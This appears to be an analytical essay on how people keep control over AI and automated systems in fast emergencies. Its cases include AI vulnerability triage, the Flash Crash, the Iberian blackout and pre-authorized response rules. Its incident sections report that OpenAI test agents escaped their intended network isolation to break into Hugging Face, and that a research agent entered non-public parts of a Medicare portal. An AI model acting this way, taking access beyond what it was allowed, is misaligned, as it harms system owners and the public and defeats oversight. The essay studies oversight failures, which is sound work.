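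Suppose one agent learns that a hospital's website reveals staff usernames, and another learns that the login page allows unlimited password guesses. Neither fact is very serious alone, but together they let an attacker into the patient records. In an ordinary test, a human team leader might notice the connection. In CERT-EU's system, an agent can notice it by reading the knowledge base, so the machines can combine the specialists' findings before a person sees them.

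The system can also prepare a patch and submit it for inclusion in the software. CERT-EU reported the flaws it found through coordinated disclosure, and it advises others to validate findings and to "keep a human in the loop for exploitation and disclosure decisions". It makes sense for a person to be involved in these decisions, since a failed attack can damage a working system and nobody can take back a published flaw. But the person who decides on disclosure receives findings that the agents have already selected and joined. CERT-EU says the system consistently finds real, exploitable flaws. It doesn't say how many false ones the system also reported or what the agents missed, so an outsider can't judge how much the human check contributes.

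The team also reports that its most valuable insights came when different human specialists worked together. For instance, analysts who track real attackers suggested what the agents should try, and incident responders used the agents' behaviour to write better detection rules. An office that kept only one person to approve the agents' output would lose this collaboration.

### Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse with an AI front end

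The United States is trying something similar at national scale. In June 2026 an executive order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The government launched it in July as Gold Eagle, and the White House (2026) promised to handle flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". The Treasury and CISA, the national CERT, run it with other agencies and private companies.

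The plan combines AI sorting with human coordination. Gold Eagle takes in reports, many written with AI, checks whether they are valid and removes duplicates. If a report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, an existing system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Analysts at the CERT Coordination Center can then contact the vendors. A spokesman for the institute that runs VINCE told Cybersecurity Dive that the system would use AI to analyze and prioritize reports before they reach the analysts.

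An AI system does part of the integrating layer's job by grouping reports that describe the same flaw and proposing an order for handling them. The analysts still settle conflicts between companies, and neither they nor the software can make anybody install a patch.

Most criticism has been about staffing. Katie Moussouris, who has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years, told Cybersecurity Dive that the coordination center couldn't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026) argues that organizations already know about more flaws than they can repair. Another reporting channel doesn't give them engineers or time to take a system offline.

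The clearinghouse would also need finders' trust, because they report voluntarily. Moussouris pointed out that finders have spent decades building relationships with the coordination center and CISA but have none with the Treasury. A single store of unpatched flaws would also be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Most people will still report first to whoever maintains the software, so the clearinghouse may receive only a small fraction of the reports.

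Critics saw some merit in it. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse could make a mass of AI reports useful if it validated them, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security company, said concern about false reports was probably out of date, and that government had an important role in telling people what to do about a flaw. The government often knows which industries interest hostile hackers, which a scan of the code wouldn't reveal.

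By late October, Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the submissions and picking out those that deserve attention. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, described this at a conference, according to MeriTalk, and added that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". He is probably right, since a flaw in a system that nobody can reach from the internet may never cause harm. But that makes ignoring a report by far the most common decision in the process, and under the plan the AI system makes the initial decision. Neither the early descriptions nor Gazlay's account gives an error rate for it. Moussouris asked the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the programme had helped.

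### News reports and smoke

WHO and fire services both use AI to choose what people look at. WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) system gathers news stories and other public reports from around the world and sorts them by subject and place. Analysts then decide which reports might describe the start of an outbreak. The ALERTCalifornia camera network uses AI to spot possible smoke, and staff at dispatch centres check the picture before they send a crew.

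False alarms are fairly easy to count in both systems. A dispatcher who zooms in on a column of dust knows within a minute that the software was wrong. Misses are harder to count, but the fire service can compare its alerts with an independent record of real fires, because people who see smoke call the emergency number whether or not a camera has detected it. An outbreak that the software misses may go undiscovered for weeks, and by then it is difficult to say which of several thousand discarded articles should have been the warning. WHO would need to review the discarded articles after each outbreak to find out.

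Software is the worst placed of the three. A flaw that everyone has missed leaves no trace until someone attacks it.

### How to tell whether people are in control

An organization that says its people make the decisions should be able to show it. Much of the evidence would be in its own records, starting with how often people overrule the AI service. The software cases already provide some figures.

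| Who checked | What the AI service claimed | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firms, to November 2026 | The flaw is real | 6% of 6,376 |
| Outside firms and Anthropic, May 2026 | The flaw is of high or critical severity | 38% of 1,752 |
| curl's maintainers, November 2026 | The flaw is a vulnerability | 89% of 45 |

People who reject that many claims are clearly not approving recommendations automatically. A low rejection rate, such as the firms' 6 percent, is harder to interpret because it could mean either that the models are very good at recognizing real bugs or that tired analysts let weak reports through. Managers can find out by planting a few false reports among the real ones without telling the analysts. If the service accepts one planted report in ten as real and the analysts catch none of those errors, their review is not working as a check.

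It would also help to compare quiet days with busy ones, because real reviewers may check less when the queue is long, as they do in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. If analysts reject 8 percent of findings when fifty are waiting but 1 percent when five hundred are, they are probably checking less carefully. A high rejection rate isn't necessarily good either, because people can reject correct findings. Curl's maintainers dismissed 40 claimed vulnerabilities, and it may take years to learn whether all of them were harmless.

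People can overrule the AI service only on the reports they see. With a system like Gold Eagle, they also need to check what the service rejected, and a random sample is enough. Suppose the service sets aside 190,000 of 200,000 reports in a year. If analysts read 300 of those, chosen at random, and find no serious flaw, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a hundred is serious. (In general, finding zero in a sample of n puts the upper limit at about 3/n.) One in a hundred could still mean 1,900 serious flaws. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, or 190 flaws, they would have to read 3,000 reports and again find none. At fifteen minutes each, that takes 750 hours, or about five months of one person's work. A government can afford this, but somebody has to budget for it, and an overloaded office will be tempted to spend those months on the reports the service selected.

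The sample only works if its readers can recognize a serious flaw and don't know how the service rated it. Otherwise automation bias will lead them to repeat the service's mistakes.

The hardest thing to show is that people could manage without the service. Curl's maintainers plainly can, since they reached a first verdict on all 45 reports by hand. They also made decisions that did not come from a scanner. Earlier in the autumn they moved a release forward by several weeks because one report described a significant flaw. Stenberg has said the project may leave the scanning programme if the findings continue to be trivial, and being able to leave gives the maintainers more control than they would have if they could only correct the service.

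At 200,000 reports a year, a national office would receive nearly 550 a day. If a first look at each took fifteen minutes, sorting them by hand would take 17 analysts working full days, including weekends. A drill could be much smaller. One day a month, analysts could sort a random tenth of the reports without the service, then compare their choices with the service's. That would keep them in practice and show roughly how much the office would miss if the service failed.

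When people can't keep up and have no rehearsed procedure to follow, they tend to limit new reports. Curl ended its payments for reports, and CERT-EU notes that HackerOne, a large platform for reporting flaws, suspended new submissions to one of its programmes in April for a similar reason. Both could do this because finders could report flaws elsewhere. If a national clearinghouse stopped taking reports, the flaws would stay with whoever had found them, including people who meant to exploit them.

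## Incident reports where events outran human decisions

A maintainer who falls behind can leave a vulnerability report until the morning, but the worst of an emergency on a stock exchange or electricity grid can be over within minutes. Investigators have reconstructed several such incidents in enough detail to separate what machines did from what people did.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

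On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered so quickly that people called it the Flash Crash. It started with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company launched a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it owned. The company set the program to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Other firms' fast trading programs first bought many of the contracts, then resold them. This increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

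Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the timeline that federal regulators published that September. With the aftermath added, it looks like this:

| Time (p.m.) | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | People | The fund company starts its selling program |
| 2:32:00 to 2:45:28 | Mostly machines | The E-mini falls 5.1 percent, and offers to buy it almost disappear |
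| 2:45:28 to 2:45:33 | A machine | The exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 to 3:08 | Mostly machines | The E-mini recovers, while many individual shares fall further before they recover too |
| After the close | People | Exchange officials agree which trades to cancel |

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had programmed its computers to pause trading when a fall in price threatened to trigger further falls. Regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose 6.4 percent.

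Five seconds is barely long enough for a person to notice that the numbers on a screen have stopped moving. The pause probably worked by giving other trading programs, and perhaps a few very alert traders, time to place buy orders. People had made the important decision earlier, when they designed the pause. The fund's program had no provision for pausing and kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

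The price turned at almost exactly the moment of the pause, which is good circumstantial evidence that the pause helped. But this is a single case, and low prices might have attracted buyers a minute later anyway.

The pause also covered only the futures contract. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, and some stopped buying shares as prices fell. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told Congress five days later that these firms may have acted properly, because the market may have been too dangerous according to their risk models. Each firm that withdrew protected itself, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010) describes one share that opened above $40, traded at one cent and then closed above $40. That one-cent price came from a placeholder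 offer that nobody had expected to use.

Schapiro thought a person would probably have prevented sales like this. She is surely right about any one of them, but the market handled more than 17 million share trades between two and three o'clock, or about 4,700 a second, so people had to repair the damage afterwards. That evening, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before the plunge, which affected 286 securities.

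### Ninety seconds, then sixteen hours

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which took until March 2026 to finish its final report. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes a combination of causes, including oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control, and power plants that disconnected themselves.

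To avoid damage, each power plant has equipment that disconnects it from the grid when the voltage rises too high. No person could react in time, so engineers choose the threshold in advance. This usually works well. In Spain, however, some of the plants that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, and power lines tend to push the voltage up when they carry less electricity. The voltage therefore rose further for the remaining plants, and more of them disconnected. ENTSO-E says that such a chain of disconnections with rising voltage had never before been part of a blackout on the continental European grid.

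The whole cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900.

Small solar installations added to the problem. Data from their manufacturers showed that many had switched off because of high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* adds that such installations can be sensitive to high voltage even when the voltage on the main transmission lines is acceptable. The people who chose the shutoff settings were thinking about protecting the panels' electronics. With enough installations set this way, the effect was to put protecting the electronics ahead of keeping Spain supplied, though nobody had decided on that priority.

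Grids also have automatic plans that cut off some customers when there isn't enough generation to serve everyone. In an ordinary shortage, this saves the rest of the system. But reducing demand tends to raise the voltage, so these plans can make matters worse when the voltage is already too high.

People led the restoration, which took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Spain's took about 640 times as long as the cascade. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers have to begin with a few that don't, usually hydroelectric ones. They connect some customers to each, keep supply and demand in balance, and gradually join the live areas together. If they hurry, an area can collapse and they have to start again. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) says hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco helped.

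Software might shorten those 16 hours by working out which line to energize next. It is less clear what a human coordinator could have done in the 90 seconds. The failures people could have prevented were older, such as the different practices for regulating voltage that the panel found.

### Nine days to connect two investigations

People had much more time when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were in an internal test of cybersecurity skills and were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI has published a technical report with dates for most of the response.

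| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A machine, then people | A monitoring tool raises an alert; OpenAI's staff trace it to a test and let the test continue |
| 5 to 7 July | A machine, then people | After an outage and another alert, staff take a compromised internal service offline, add protections and resume testing |
| 11 to 13 July | Machines | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
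| 16 July | People | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | People | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | A machine, then people | A new alert starts another investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | People | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | People | OpenAI discloses its part in public |

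The intrusion took the agents three days, and OpenAI took nine days from its start to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact, each with part of the evidence, but apparently neither knew what the other had. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

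OpenAI had held some of the evidence for weeks. In late May, a team there noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, staff investigating the outage found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI says its incident response leaders still didn't understand how the agents were exchanging messages or why it mattered. Several specialists had findings, but the company had nothing in place to combine them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

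Hindsight makes the alert of 27 June look clearer than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other alerts the on-call staff dealt with that week, or how many were harmless. The company also wrote this account of its own failure, although it hired outside experts to validate the main findings.

Once people understood the situation, they moved quickly. Responders removed many of the agents' accounts and message channels within the first hours of 20 July. It took longer to find every copy of the models involved, and OpenAI shut down the last one it had identified on 29 July.

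A rule written in advance would probably have done better than the staff did on 27 June. If an alert about a network scan had automatically stopped the test that caused it, OpenAI would have lost some computing time. But people could have restarted the test the next day, and they did resume testing on 7 July, four days before the attack, after repairs they evidently thought sufficient. The rule would therefore also have needed a condition for restarting.

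### An email to a public inbox

While reviewing its agents' past activity, OpenAI found an earlier case. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in most reports), one of its agents was researching medical spending when it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to set out what happened next by day and hour.

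OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. At least 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the message 35 and a half hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began validating the report on Monday, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day. The prime minister's office heard about it the following Saturday.

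The agent's break-in took about an hour, and the portal stayed online for another 88 days. The government called the impact low, and neither it nor OpenAI found any sign that the agent had seen patients' records. But anyone else who found the same weakness that summer could have used it.

The speed of the machines caused none of this delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anybody, but had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the email. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that staff had treated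 the matter as technical and looked for technical people to tell.

This is another decision that people could have made beforehand. A standing rule to notify the owner of an affected system within 24 hours of discovery would have saved four weeks, even if the first message said very little. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a similar early warning from manufacturers. OpenAI has since adopted something similar. It now monitors training runs in real time and told the government of New South Wales about a later case within 48 hours, according to Kwon. The recipient also needs a rule for handling warnings, or they may sit in an inbox for a day and a half.

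### What people have to fix in advance

A pre-authorized action needs at least five parts: a trigger, an action, a limit on how far the action can go, an expiry, and someone to restore normal conditions. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule for individual shares, approved by the SEC in June 2010, that had nearly all of them. The invented rule from the port city, which let the supply service send medicine without asking, had fewer.

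| Part | Share trading, June 2010 | Medicine in the port city |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The price moves 10 percent within five minutes | A hospital confirms three cases |
| Action | All American exchanges stop trading the share | The supply service sends medicine |
| Limit | That share only | 500 courses per hospital |
| Expiry | Five minutes | None |
| Who restores | The exchanges | Nobody |

The officials who wrote the rule in March limited what one hospital could receive but forgot to limit the total. If twelve hospitals each confirmed a third case on the same morning, the service would follow the rule, send 500 courses to each and empty the city's stock of 6,000. Nobody has the job of retrieving medicine from a hospital that turns out not to need it. The rule also has no end date, so it would still apply years later, when the city might have a different drug or face a different disease.

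Restoring normal conditions can be the hardest part to design. If an exchange simply switches trading back on, the fastest programs get the first trades and prices may start falling again. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore recommend short pauses followed by an auction, in which everybody submits orders and the exchange matches them all at once.

The best candidates for pre-authorization are actions that people can undo cheaply. Suppose that acting at once, instead of waiting for a person, prevents harm worth B if the emergency is real. If it is a false alarm, the action costs C. Where p is the probability that the emergency is real, acting automatically makes sense when

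p > C / (B + C)

For example, an AI responder might disconnect a hospital's booking system when it detects an attack. If B is 100 and a needless brief disconnection does 5 units of harm, the responder should act whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 5 percent. If disconnecting also destroyed records, raising the harm to 100, the threshold would be 50 percent. The responder can therefore act on weaker evidence when people can reverse a mistaken disconnection in ten minutes.

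B includes only the extra harm that happens while a person is deciding, so it may be close to zero in an emergency as slow as the Ebola epidemic.

Judging whether an action is reversible by looking at one machine can also be misleading. A single power plant that disconnects can normally return to a working grid easily. When nearly all of Spain's plants disconnected together, there was no working grid to return to, and restoring it took 16 hours. C depends on how many other rules are triggered at the same moment, which the person setting the threshold for one plant can't see.

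Cancelling a trade doesn't undo all its effects. The exchanges could reverse the worst trades of 6 May, but they chose the 60 percent cut-off only after the market had closed. A firm that bought a falling share at 2:46 and sold it at 2:50 couldn't be sure that both trades would stand. According to the regulators' report, quoted by Benzinga, such doubts can make firms less willing to trade, which is harmful when the market is falling. People who intend to reverse an automatic action should decide in advance how they will do it.

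### Conditions that nobody foresaw

On 6 May the Dow Jones index fell as much as 9.16 percent below its previous close, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breakers. The breakers had a threshold and a duration, and as far as anyone knows they were in working order, but their designers seem to have had a deeper, slower crash in mind.

The five-second pause happened to suit the Flash Crash, in which prices fell for little reason and buyers soon came back. The regulators' advisory committee thought five seconds could be too short if important news were driving prices down, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Traders would then need time to read the news. A computer that receives only prices and orders can't easily distinguish the two situations during the fall.

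Rules can also interfere with each other. When a share price moved far enough, the New York Stock Exchange switched that share from automatic trading to a slower auction run by a person, to give buyers time to appear. But by 2010 there were many other exchanges, so orders could avoid the slowdown by going to exchanges that might have even fewer buyers. Some people thought the slowdown had drained buyers from the market, and others thought it had attracted them. Five days after the crash, Schapiro had not yet reached a conclusion. Shortly before the steepest fall, two exchanges had also begun to ignore a third exchange's prices, under a rule that allowed this if they believed its systems were faulty. The third exchange said its systems were working.

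Fixed rules are even weaker against an opponent, who can learn them. Services Australia could reasonably make it a rule to take a minor website offline as soon as it receives a credible report of a break-in. That would have saved four days in September. But anyone who could write a convincing email could then shut the website down, so the agency would need a trigger that is hard to fake, such as evidence in its own logs.

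### Whether the people who write the rules are still coordinating

Defenders of human coordination can call the five-second pause a success, even though nobody was making a decision at 2:45:28, because they count setting rules in advance as a way of directing a machine. The exchange's staff had already put orderly prices ahead of uninterrupted trading, and its computer applied that priority when there was no time to consult them. This fits Drexler's argument that people can slowly develop strategies that include very fast reactions.

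The objection is that new conflicts between rules need a decision while the event is happening. People wrote every rule that operated in Spain, but each wrote for a particular plant, network or type of inverter, and nobody had planned how the rules would work together. These people were specialists, and it would be generous to call them the integrating layer, whose jobs include settling conflicts between specialists. The same is true of the American exchanges, where each set of rules may have been sensible alone.

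The objection seems right about what was missing, but a person may not have been able to supply it. A coordinator with complete authority over the Iberian grid would have had 90 seconds to notice an unprecedented kind of failure, understand it, and tell hundreds of plants to stay connected. This is probably the strongest argument for a central machine agent, which could have watched the whole grid and acted within a second or two. But before trusting it with that power, operators would have had to test it on a type of failure that none of them had seen. A capable agent might cope with surprises better than a fixed threshold does, but these four incidents don't show whether it would.

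People can get some of the benefit by giving one office authority over all the rules that might interact. That office could simulate the rules together and look for combinations like twelve hospitals on one morning, or a thousand inverters with the same setting. It would find some conflicts beforehand, though presumably not all.

It could also prefer actions that gain time. A five-minute halt in a share's trading lets a person check whether the company has announced something, which a five-second pause does not. Similarly, if a rule stops a suspicious AI test, staff can decide in the morning whether to restart it, and a conflict that nobody foresaw reaches a person before much has happened. This works for share trading, software and shipments of medicine. But people can't pause an epidemic while they think, or an electricity grid, which has to match supply with demand at every moment.

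The people who write rules also have to keep rewriting them. Four days after the Flash Crash, Schapiro met the leaders of six markets, who agreed on the outline of common circuit breakers. The new rule for individual shares followed in June. This coordination took about a month and settled one of the conflicts between exchanges that had done damage in May. That was fast enough because the exchanges still worked in much the same way in June. If the developer of an AI responder updates it every few weeks, the rules may be out of date before the office has finished testing them.
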